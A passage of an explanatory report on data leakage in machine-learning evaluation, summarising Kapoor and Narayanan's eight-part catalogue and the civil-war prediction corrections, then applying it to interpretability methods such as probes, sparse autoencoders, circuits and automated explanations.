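# Data leakage in the evaluation of interpretability methods

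## What is data leakage, and which kinds have been catalogued?

Data leakage is a common error in testing machine-learning models. It occurs when researchers train or test a model with information that would not be available in the cases they want to draw conclusions about, and it usually makes the test score too high. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from patients' records will score very well if the records list blood-pressure drugs, but it will be of little use for undiagnosed patients. Researchers have found leakage in about thirty scientific fields, from genomics to law.

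Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network, and they evaluate their methods much as other researchers evaluate predictive models. They fit a method to some data, run it on a test and report a score, so the errors that inflate a predictive model's score can inflate theirs too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, compiled the fullest catalogue of these errors from failures in fields such as medicine and political science. Extending the catalogue to interpretability relies on analogy, and each step of the analogy needs its own argument.

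### The basic terms

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Test data are examples the researcher holds back to test how well the finished model does on cases it was not trained on. A feature is an input variable to a predictive model, such as a patient's age or a country's income. Interpretability papers often use "feature" differently, to mean a unit of a dictionary, which is more clearly called a latent.

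A neural network processes an input by computing long vectors of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A dictionary (technically, a sparse autoencoder) is a learned set of directions that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active units. Each unit is called a latent, and ideally it responds to something a person can name, such as mentions of a city. Dictionaries can have many thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use automated explanations, in which one language model describes what a latent responds to and another scores the description.

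A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given task. It is usually scored on faithfulness, which is how well the subset reproduces what the whole network does. All these scores are difficult to validate because nobody knows the correct interpretation of an ordinary network. To avoid this problem, researchers use ground-truth testbeds. They build or train a network whose correct interpretation they know in advance, then check whether a method recovers it.

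### The definition

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answers it should give that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. The relationship does not hold in the wider set of cases that the scientific claim is about, which the paper calls the "distribution of scientific interest" and we call the "target distribution" below. A model that has learned the spurious relationship will therefore usually do better on the test than on those cases.

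Under this definition, whether a practice leaks depends on the claim being made. For example, many of the kidney-disease models covered in a 2026 review, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, took as inputs the laboratory values that doctors use to define the disease. Such a model may be useful for automating today's diagnosis, but its high score is very weak evidence that a computer can foresee kidney disease, because the inputs already contain something close to the answer.

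Scores can also be too high for reasons other than leakage. If 98 per cent of countries are at peace in a given year, a model that always predicts peace is 98 per cent accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan class this as a bad choice of metric, which they count separately from leakage, as they do poor data and missing code.

### The eight kinds

The catalogue has three branches. In the first, L1, the researcher fails to keep training and test data apart.

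The crudest form of leakage is having no test set (L1.1). For example, a researcher might fit a model to the brain scans of forty patients and then report how well it classifies those same patients. A flexible model can memorise its examples, including their noise, so the score partly measures memorisation.

A researcher may also have a test set but pre-process all the data before splitting it (L1.2). Pre-processing is everything a researcher does to the data before fitting the model, such as filling gaps, rescaling, and balancing the classes. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is oversampling, in which the researcher adds examples of a rare class, often by copying existing ones. If the researcher copies them before the split, some copies end up in the training data and their originals in the test data.

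Feature selection on all the data (L1.3) is subtler because it can cause leakage even when the model is fitted only on the training data. Suppose a study has measured thousands of genes in a hundred people, and the researcher first picks the fifty genes that best separate the sick from the healthy. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. If the researcher includes the test patients when choosing, some of the fifty genes will match those patients by chance, and the test score will overstate how well the model predicts disease in new people.

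The last kind in this branch, duplicates in the dataset (L1.4), needs no action by the researcher. For example, an X-ray may have entered a public collection twice, from two hospitals' archives, and a random split can then put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

The second branch, L2, has one entry, illegitimate features. The model receives an input it should not have, typically a stand-in for the answer. The blood-pressure case comes from a real study, which used the taking of anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature for predicting hypertension. The model would not have this information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this branch, because deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the field. Instead, they ask researchers to justify their choice of features.

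In the third branch, L3, the training and test data may be quite separate, but the test data do not represent the target distribution.

Temporal leakage (L3.1) occurs when a model is claimed to predict the future but some of its test data predate its training data. For example, if a model of civil war is trained on data from 1995 and tested on data from 1985, its training data contain information about what happened after the events it is meant to predict. Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the records and tests on each portion in turn, causes this leakage whenever the records have dates.

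Training and test samples can also depend on each other (L3.2), as when both sets include data from the same patient. In one histopathology study, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but different images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, so the test didn't measure performance on new patients. Protein families cause the same problem in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this dependence is harmless if the claim is about cases that depend on one another in the same way. They also concede that the problem has no general solution, since researchers may not know which samples depend on each other.

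Sampling bias (L3.3) occurs when researchers test on a sample that doesn't represent the population they make claims about. For example, a study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and then made claims about the general population. The bias can also be geographical, as when researchers test a model in one region and claim that it works in others. Kapoor and Narayanan try to distinguish sampling bias from an ordinary failure to generalise. A pneumonia model that works on one hospital's images and fails on another's is limited, but this becomes leakage only if the researchers test it at the first hospital and make claims about hospitals in general. In practice, the distinction depends on how carefully researchers word their abstracts.

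### What the catalogue added to earlier work

The best-known earlier account is *Leakage in data mining*, a 2012 journal article by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues that expanded a conference paper from the year before. They defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available to the model. Their motivation came partly from their own industrial work and partly from controversies in public prediction contests, including the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. To prevent leakage, Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich proposed careful data management followed by a "learn-predict separation", under which nothing that belongs to the prediction stage may influence the learning stage. Simon Roth notes in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) that this scheme sorts leaks by whether a feature or a training example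 is illegitimate, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan sort them by where in the pipeline the fault occurs.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main addition is to count a mismatch between the test set and the target distribution as leakage. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias in particular. One can object that this stretches the word, because when a researcher drops the borderline autism cases, no information about the answers reaches the model, and statisticians already had a good name for the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that sampling bias has the same cause as the other kinds, a spurious correlation between features and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. That reply holds only if leakage is defined by spurious relationships rather than by information flow, so the dispute is about which definition to adopt. For someone checking a published score,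 the wider definition is more useful because it also covers scores that are too high even though the split was clean.

They also argue that the older remedies do not suit science. In a contest, an impartial third party builds the dataset and keeps the test answers secret until the end. In engineering, a company can release a model on a small scale and see how well it works. A scientist usually has the whole dataset on one machine from the start and has nothing to deploy. Interpretability researchers are mostly in the same position as the scientist, and they have often built the test as well.

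### The survey of seventeen fields

To find out how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had documented failures of machine-learning studies in their own field. They found 22 such reviews across 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. Leakage appeared in all 22 reviews.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe this figure as a lower bound because fields use different words for the same faults, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most of the reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. The figure also doesn't estimate how often leakage occurs in general, since it comes from reviews that had found something wrong. Rates within individual reviews could be high. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reports leakage in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in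 neuropsychiatry, and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

The preprint's total of 329 papers, from only 20 reviews, was higher than the journal's. A recount probably explains most of the difference. In the preprint, all 62 papers in a review of radiology models count as affected, but the authors' later list includes only 16 from that review. The number from a review of computer security fell from 30 to 22.

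That later list is on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. Nearly a quarter of those papers come from one review of legal prediction, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers. The list names the faults each review reported, so readers can count how often each kind appears. Several reviews reported more than one kind.

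| Code | Kind of leakage | Reviews reporting it, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 | No test set | 14 |
| L1.2 | Pre-processing on all the data | 10 |
| L1.3 | Feature selection on all the data | 9 |
| L1.4 | Duplicates | 4 |
| L2 | Illegitimate features | 7 |
| L3.1 | Temporal leakage | 4 |
| L3.2 | Dependent samples | 11 |
| L3.3 | Sampling bias | 6 |

The textbook error at the top is the most frequent, but it is also the easiest to spot from the text of a paper. Duplicates and illegitimate features often show up only in the data or the code, so their low counts may be due more to how reviewers check papers than to how rarely researchers make these errors.

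A paper on the list may still have a correct conclusion. According to Princeton University's page, a failure of this kind shows only that the evidence is insufficient or that the claim holds more narrowly than first thought. Someone has to correct the error and rerun the analysis to learn whether the conclusion still holds.

### The civil-war study

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for civil war prediction. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to study why civil wars break out. From about 2016, several papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), predicted civil war far better than logistic regression.

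The search found 124 papers from January 2016 to mid-May 2021. Of these, 15 were about predicting civil war and used separate training and test data, and 12 of the 15 had published their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals of political science and international relations.

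Three of the four trace back to one dataset. David Muchlinski and colleagues published a random-forest model in 2016. They filled the gaps in their data by imputation, in which a program estimates each missing value from the values present, and they imputed the training and test data together. Over 95 per cent of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all.

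Kapoor and Narayanan explain how the test labels leaked. Suppose a row of the test data covers a country and year in which a war began, and its figure for agricultural exports is missing. The imputation program estimates the missing figure from the whole table, including the column that records whether war broke out. War years in the training rows tend to have certain export figures, so the program fills the gap with a figure typical of war years. A model that has learned the same pattern from the training rows can then use the exports figure to infer that war broke out.

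The leak also favoured the random forest over logistic regression. In the original data, the export figures for war and peace overlapped heavily. Among the values that the program had filled in, they did not overlap, and those for peace were concentrated in a narrow band. A random forest can learn that values in that band indicate peace, whereas logistic regression can only learn that higher values make war more or less likely, so it gained less from the leak.

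A simulation shows the effect without the complications of real data. Kapoor and Narayanan generated 2,000 cases, half with war and half without. Each case had a single feature, drawn from a standard normal distribution, with one added if there was war. The values for war and no war overlap so much that even the best possible rule classifies only about 69 per cent of cases correctly. They then deleted between 0 and 95 per cent of the feature's values, imputed the training and test data together, and measured a random forest's accuracy on the test half, repeating this 100 times. Deleting data destroys information, so accuracy without leakage should fall towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the measured accuracy rose as more values were deleted.

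The second and third papers, by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood and by Yu Wang, reused the training data that Muchlinski's group had already imputed and split it for their own tests, so they had the same fault. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, the first version of their study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) note the irony that Wang's paper was itself a critique of the Muchlinski paper. It was one of two published critiques, and the imputation went unnoticed in both.

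The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (not the Kaufman who wrote on leakage in 2012), used illegitimate features. The researchers gave their models every variable in a standard dataset except the target. Some of these variables counted the civil wars in progress according to other researchers' lists.

The scores below are from the 2022 preprint. Most are AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen war case above a randomly chosen peaceful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last row is accuracy.

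| Study | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019), accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In Wang's study, the lead of the complex models shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01. Even the remaining lead depends on shuffled cross-validation, which mixes the years across training and test sets. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80. In Aaron Kaufman's study, the drop is only 1.6 points, but none of the corrected models beats a simple rule that predicts for each country whatever happened there the year before.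 That rule is right 97.5 per cent of the time.

Leakage can inflate the scores of simple models too. In the Muchlinski comparison, every model's score fell after the correction, and one logistic regression went from 0.90 to 0.57. But in the Colaresi and Wang studies, the best logistic regression gained nothing from the leak, and its corrected score is slightly higher. Because some methods gained a great deal from leakage and others little or nothing, it can distort the ranking of methods, which was the subject of these papers.

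Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and the original did not mention the missing 95 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a questionnaire, the model info sheet, in which researchers argue that each kind of leakage is absent.

### How much each kind inflates a score

The catalogue does not rank its eight kinds of leakage by severity. Two preprints from 2026 try to, by running an analysis twice on the same data, once cleanly and once with a single deliberate leak. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 such comparisons on eight small datasets with three types of model. Roth used 2,047 datasets. Both studied tabular data and classical models, with no neural networks, so their figures are better evidence about which leakage mechanisms are dangerous than about how many points a probe or a dictionary would gain. A point below means 0.01 of AUC.

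Pre-processing on all the data covers several practices, and their effects differ widely. Textbooks warn against computing each variable's average and spread on the full dataset before splitting it, but this is nearly harmless. Sharma measured a change of −0.01 points, and Roth found no effect above half a point in any of nine conditions of this general type. Oversampling before the split has the same code, L1.2, but Roth found much larger gains from it, about 7 points with 2,000 rows and almost 25 points with 50 rows.

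Whether a version is harmful depends mostly on whether it uses the answers. Sharma shows this with target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the people in it. If a category has *c* members and the average includes a test case, that case's own answer makes up roughly 1/*c* of the value the model receives for it. Sharma applied the technique to a category with no real connection to the outcome, so any gain had to come from the leak. The gain was 5.87 points with about two members per category, 1.24 with ten, and 0.61 with fifty. Imputation shows the same pattern. Sharma removed 20 per cent of the values and filled the gaps with each variable's median over the full dataset, which ignores the answers, and scores barely moved. The imputation in the Muchlinski paper used the answers and had to supply 95 per cent of the test data, and it added 30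 points.

The gain from leaky feature selection grows with the number of candidate features per example, which would explain why the two preprints report different results. Roth found an average gain of only 0.1 points on datasets of ordinary shape, but 1.8 points on datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, with individual cases as high as 10. Sharma found a gain of 1.93 points after adding at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset. A researcher who searches thousands of latents with a few hundred labelled prompts has far more than one candidate for every ten examples.

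The size of the gain also depends on how strong the real signal is. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a 2024 study of brain scans, reports the effect of selecting features on all the data for three prediction tasks. For age, which scans predict well, the correlation between prediction and truth rose by 0.03. For performance on a reasoning test, it rose by 0.17. For attention problems, it rose from 0.01 without the leak to 0.48 with it. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, a 2026 study of detection from brain waves, reports that leaky feature selection raised performance by 8.72 per cent on average over three datasets.

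Duplicates help models most when they are good at memorising. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test cases into the training data, random forests gained 2.55 points and logistic regression gained 0.65. Roth tried six types of model and found the largest effects for decision trees with no limit on their growth, which can fit every training example exactly, and for nearest-neighbour models, which store the examples.

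The most widespread effect Roth found came from trying ten versions of a model on the test data and reporting the best. The catalogue has no separate code for this practice, but it plainly belongs under L1. It added 4 points on average and raised the score in 92 per cent of datasets. Part of the gain is real, because some versions are better than the randomly chosen version used for comparison. Roth estimates that about 90 per cent of the gain was luck at the typical size of about 1,900 rows, assuming that variation between random seeds is pure noise. At 100,000 rows, the luck had almost disappeared and the remaining gain reflected real differences between models.

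There is much less evidence for the third branch. Roth found only 14 datasets with genuine dates outside finance. Shuffling the years added 2.3 points on average, but the effect was positive in just 57 per cent of the datasets. The largest effect, in credit-card fraud, fell from 12 points on a sample of 20,000 rows to 1.3 on the full data. Roth had only one dataset for dependent samples, on advertisement clicks, and the gain there was 1 point. Most public datasets no longer have the identity columns this test requires. Neither preprint measured sampling bias or illegitimate features. For illegitimate features, the best available figures still come from corrections of individual studies, such as the 1.6 points of accuracy in the civil-war case, which was the models' entire lead over predicting a repeat of last year's outcome.

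## What counts as training data, test data and an illegitimate feature in interpretability?

Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue assumes a model that takes inputs and predicts answers, as a probe does when it predicts a label from activations. Circuits and written explanations fit this description less obviously, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to include them. It treats every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer questions about the network, and measures how far the surrogate's answers are from the true ones. A circuit has to reproduce the full network's output after the researcher disables everything else. A dictionary has to rebuild the activation vector, and an automated explanation has to let a reader predict where a latent fires. Each of these tasks has a right answer, so information about that answer can leak.

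### The four steps of a study

We can split an interpretability study into four steps. The researcher first fits the method, which means training it or deriving an explanation from data. They then select among its outputs, for example by picking a few latents out of thousands. They tune its settings, such as how sparse a dictionary should be. Finally, they score the result and publish the number. Researchers often go back and forth between the first three steps.

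| Method | Fit | Select | Tune | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled activations, to train the classifier | Labelled activations, to choose a layer and token position | Labelled activations, to set the penalty on large weights | Labelled activations, for accuracy |
| Dictionary | Activations from a large body of text | Labelled prompts, to find latents that match a concept | Activations from text, to set size and sparsity | Activations, for reconstruction error, or labelled prompts, for how well the chosen latents detect the concept |
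| Circuit | Task prompts, to measure each component's contribution | Task prompts, to decide which components to keep | Task prompts, to set the circuit's size and what replaces the removed components | Task prompts, for faithfulness |
| Automated explanation | Text excerpts on which the latent fires, for the explaining model to read | Text excerpts, to choose among candidate explanations | Excerpts for a sample of latents, to settle the instructions | Text excerpts, for how well a second model predicts where the latent fires |

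The data in the first three columns all count as training data, because they shape what the researcher then scores. Test data are the data used to compute the published score. Kapoor and Narayanan require the test set to stay separate throughout pre-processing, modelling and evaluation, not just during fitting.

Overfitting is easy to overlook when nobody trains any weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, researchers usually find a circuit for a task by measuring how much each component contributes on each prompt, then combining the measurements over many prompts. A component that happens to matter on those prompts will enter the circuit, and the circuit will look more faithful on them than on new ones.

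"Training data" is also ambiguous, because an evaluation can involve up to three models, each with its own training data. The network under study learned from one body of text, and the researcher fitted the interpretability method to another. If a language model writes or scores the explanations, it learned from a third.

Prompts that the network saw in training are usually harmless as test data, because the network is the object of study and the claim is about what it does. The overlap matters only if the claim covers unfamiliar text, which the network may process differently from text it has memorised. A model used to explain the network is part of the method, so its training text counts as fitting data. Researchers who use a commercial model usually cannot inspect that text.

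### Illegitimate features

In the civil-war studies, the features were columns in a table. In interpretability, the equivalent is all the information the method can use to produce the answer that the researcher scores. Any of this information is illegitimate if it lets the method reach the right answer by a route other than the one claimed. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways language models obtain test answers, uses almost the same criterion. It counts earlier access to the test material as contamination only when that access provides such a route.

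Whether information is legitimate therefore depends on the claim being tested. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model runs its own experiments on a circuit and describes what each component does. They scored these descriptions against explanations that human researchers had already published, some of which the language model may have memorised. Using a memorised explanation is fine if the claim is only that the descriptions are correct, but the explanation is an illegitimate feature if the claim is that the system can analyse a circuit nobody has studied.

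An illegitimate feature can also come from how a researcher builds the test items. In a simulation test, a language model reads an explanation and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. In a fuzzing test, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) points out that some public tools crop each passage around the token where the latent fires most strongly. A token's position then reveals the answer, so a scorer can do well without reading the explanation.

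The word "leakage" has another meaning in work on concept-based models, which predict concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predict the label from those concepts. A concept representation "leaks" if it carries information beyond its own concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it is unclear in what sense this makes such models less interpretable when the named concepts are not enough to determine the label. This kind of leakage concerns what a model's representations contain, and a model that has it can still have a valid test score.

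### The eight kinds in interpretability

The table below matches each kind of leakage to a practice in interpretability. This report assigns all eight codes by analogy, but a source describes the practice for three of them. Chen also cites Kapoor and Narayanan on leakage but doesn't give the problem a code.

| Code | Matching practice in interpretability | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | Reporting a circuit's faithfulness on the prompts used to find it | Made here |
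| L1.2 Pre-processing on all the data | Averaging activations over all prompts, including the scoring prompts, and using the averages to replace removed components | Made here |
| L1.3 Feature selection on all the data | Searching all the labelled prompts for the latents that best match a concept, then scoring those latents on some of the same prompts | Made here |
| L1.4 Duplicates | Fitting and scoring a dictionary on text that contains the same passage twice | Made here |
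| L2 Illegitimate features | Building test items whose layout shows where the latent fires | Practice described by Chen, code assigned here |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | Asking a language model to rediscover results published before its training ended | Described by Haklay and colleagues as memorisation, code assigned here |
| L3.2 Dependent samples | Putting tokens from one prompt, or prompts from one template, on both sides of the split | Made here |
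| L3.3 Sampling bias | Scoring on hand-picked examples or one narrow dataset and claiming more | Described by Barez and colleagues as cherry-picking, code assigned here |

L3.1 is the loosest match. If a language model's training text contains the answer, it in effect contains a test item, so the problem fits L1 equally well. The date is still the most useful thing to check, because a researcher who cannot search the training text can at least compare the model's cut-off with the date of publication. Tuning on the test data also belongs under L1.

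Two searches of preprints and one of the wider web found no published audit that checks interpretability papers for all eight kinds of leakage, though they could easily have missed one that uses different vocabulary. The closest is *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which checked ten papers, and later thirty, for a statement of the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, although the coders of the thirty read only titles, abstracts and publication details. This problem is separate from leakage, because even if a circuit scores well on fresh prompts, it could remain unclear whether it is the mechanism the network uses.

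General guidance on evaluating interpretability methods only partly covers the use of separate data for fitting and scoring. Barez and colleagues propose a five-step evaluation protocol, but none of the steps requires the researcher to keep the two sets of data apart. One of their suggested measures does use held-out inputs, to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

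### Defining the bias

To say how much leakage matters in a given study, we need a quantity to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes an explanation's average error over all the questions it is meant to answer from its average error over the finite sample that a researcher happened to collect. We can adapt this to scores:

bias = expected score on the scoring data actually used − expected score on a fresh draw from the target distribution

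Both terms refer to the same finished probe, dictionary, circuit or explanation. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the whole study, each with new data for every step. A study without leakage can still get a lucky score, but averaging over repetitions removes the effect of luck and leaves the effect of leakage.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, none related to truth, and each sorts 100 prompts into true and false as if by independent coin flips. A typical latent gets about 50 right, but the best will get about 66. If the researcher picks that latent and reports its score on the same prompts, the score will be about 66 per cent. Its expected score on fresh prompts is 50 per cent, so the reported score is biased upward by about 16 points.

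The bias can arise in two ways. First, the scoring data may have influenced the earlier steps or may depend on the fitting data, as in all of L1 and in L3.2. Second, the scoring data may come from the wrong population, as in L3.3, or contain a cue that the target cases lack, as in L2. A clean random split prevents the scoring data from influencing the earlier steps, but it does not correct a wrong population or remove a cue, because both halves of the data will have the same fault.

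Some misleading results are unbiased under this definition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe can, to some extent, read the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. The accuracy is cross-validated, and nothing suggests that the test sentences leaked, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. A better split between training and test data would not guard against that mistake, but a comparison with a random network would.

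### Four levels of holding out

A researcher can hold out tokens, prompts, tasks or whole networks, and should choose the level that the claim generalises over.

Held-out tokens are enough for a claim about the remaining words in the same documents. A claim about new documents requires holding out whole prompts, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. Prompts written from one template also share their grammar and most of their wording. For example, indirect object identification, a well-studied task, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the network should complete with "Mary". Changing the names and the store gives a new prompt, but it hardly tests whether a circuit handles the same grammar in ordinary prose.

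A claim that a method finds circuits in general requires held-out tasks, while a claim about language models, or about a method's performance on networks it was not developed on, requires held-out networks. Holding out a higher level, such as networks, doesn't ensure that lower levels, such as prompts, are held out too. A researcher may test a method on a new network while reusing the prompts that guided its design. The sample size also depends on the level, so a study with a million tokens from one network has a sample size of one for any claim about networks.

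Testing an explanation of one network on new prompts does not show whether it holds for other networks. Modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2), is an example. Earlier researchers had found that some small networks do it with what became known as the Clock algorithm, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar structure tend to use a qualitatively different algorithm, the Pizza, and that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one to the other. A twelve-hour clock has only 144 pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher who found the Clock in one network could check it on every pair and still not know which algorithm another network uses.

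*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that Clock and Pizza networks differ at a low level but carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. This more abstract claim may hold, but the evidence for it also came from examining both kinds of network.

Language models vary in the same way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that look back at the previous token in four sizes of the open Pythia models. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network was much less consistent. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that the layer containing the heads that matter for ambiguous words varied markedly between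 versions of the smallest Pythia model. A claim about which layer a head is in may therefore not hold when the same model is retrained, although there is some evidence from more than one network about when previous-token heads form.

### Does the catalogue apply to research on methods?

Kapoor and Narayanan restrict their catalogue to studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude modelling contests and methods research, which aims to create and improve widely applicable techniques. Much of interpretability looks like methods research, so the catalogue may not apply to it.

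Many interpretability claims are scientific claims about a network. A probe's accuracy is the evidence for "This network represents whether a sentence is true", and a faithfulness score is the evidence for "These heads carry out indirect object identification". Other claims are that one method outscores another on a stated benchmark. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models, and a ranking on those tasks and models is a result in its own right.

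But few researchers stop at ranking methods. They also want to know which method will work on a new network. Any answer is a claim about a wider population of networks, and the test score is the evidence for it. The civil-war papers also compared methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan still counted them as science because the papers drew conclusions about predicting wars. In those papers, leakage had distorted the ranking itself.

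The exemption for contests also depends on the answers staying secret, but researchers who build a ground-truth testbed and score their own method on it know the answers throughout. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the validity of claims in the areas they excluded deserves investigation, so they seem to have left those areas for other work rather than judged leakage there harmless. The objection holds only for claims about the benchmark itself.

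### Claims about a fixed set of inputs

A researcher may also reply that they are only describing what a network did on certain inputs. If this is true, the target distribution is the set of inputs already scored, so there is nothing to generalise to and the bias is zero. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a task, and single-prompt circuits need no held-out prompts. A study of all 144 sums on one network doesn't need them either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. It asks other authors to state whether their claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

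This defence fails when the conclusion covers more than the inputs studied. A claim to have found "the circuit for indirect object identification" is about a task, even if the paper lists the 100 prompts used to find it. Naming a latent or a neuron is also a broader claim, because the name implies that the unit will respond to the same thing on other inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes earlier work in which neurons of the language model BERT seemed interpretable only because the researchers had used a single dataset. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" latent that was found on chat data but did not generalise to web text.

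Causal claims can go beyond the data even when there is only one prompt. To test a component, researchers replace its activations with others, often taken from a second prompt, and see how the output changes. This shows the effect of that particular replacement. If they conclude that the component is necessary in general, they are generalizing to a population of possible replacements from which they have sampled only a few.

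The defence also does not protect against illegitimate features. Suppose an explanation scores 90 per cent on a fixed set of excerpts because the cropping reveals the answers. The scorer did get 90 per cent on those excerpts, but this does not show whether the explanation describes the latent, even on those excerpts.

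## Does it matter if dictionaries and probes are scored on the activations they were trained on?

It matters a great deal for a probe, because a probe often has more weights than training examples and can then fit any labels. A dictionary trained in one pass over a large corpus can memorise much less of its data, so its training and held-out scores should be nearly equal. A small dictionary trained for many passes over a few thousand prompts falls between these two cases, but the studies discussed below do not measure the gap between its training and held-out scores.

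### A probe trained on random labels

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 prompts and records one activation vector for each. Each vector has 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The researcher labels the prompts "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, then trains a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive.

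The probe fits the labels perfectly if the total is +1 for every "yes" prompt and −1 for every "no" prompt. This gives 1,000 equations in 2,305 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. The equations always have a solution if the points are in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. More generally, a hyperplane can separate points in general position, whatever their labels, if the number of points is at most the number of dimensions plus one.

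The probe's training accuracy is therefore 100 per cent. Its accuracy on new prompts is 50 per cent, no better than chance, because their labels are coin tosses too, so the bias is 50 points. The training accuracy would also have been 100 per cent if the researcher had used real labels, such as whether each sentence is true, so it cannot show whether the network represents truth.

Collecting more prompts reduces overfitting only slowly. With 4,610 prompts, twice the number of unknowns, the chance that some plane separates randomly labeled points is still one half. A penalty on large weights can prevent a perfect fit, but unless the penalty is strong, the probe will still do far better on its training prompts than on new ones.

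A probe with very few inputs can memorise much less, because memorisation depends on how many weights the probe can adjust for each example. Suppose the researcher picks a single latent in advance and fits only a threshold and which side of it counts as "yes". On 1,000 prompts with random labels, the best threshold will usually get about 52 or 53 per cent right.

Holding out prompts is an easy remedy. A test on 200 held-out prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small compared with a bias of 50 points.

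### Which dictionary scores can be inflated?

Dictionaries are trained without labels, but they can still memorise activations. Training favours low reconstruction error and few active latents, so overfitting improves these two scores most directly. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every training activation would reconstruct each of them perfectly using a single active latent, but would do badly on new activations.

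Leakage is less of a risk when researchers test whether a dictionary recovers planted directions. In some testbeds, they create activations by adding together directions they have chosen, then check whether the dictionary learns those directions. If they compare the dictionary's weights with the planted directions, the score doesn't use any test activations, and a dictionary that has memorised noise will tend to score lower. But some researchers instead check whether a latent fires on the right examples, and that score can be too high if the dictionary was trained on the same examples.

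An explanation score may be too high if the latent responds more cleanly to text from the dictionary's training corpus than to new text, or if the explaining model has already read the excerpts used in the test.

### How much can a dictionary memorise?

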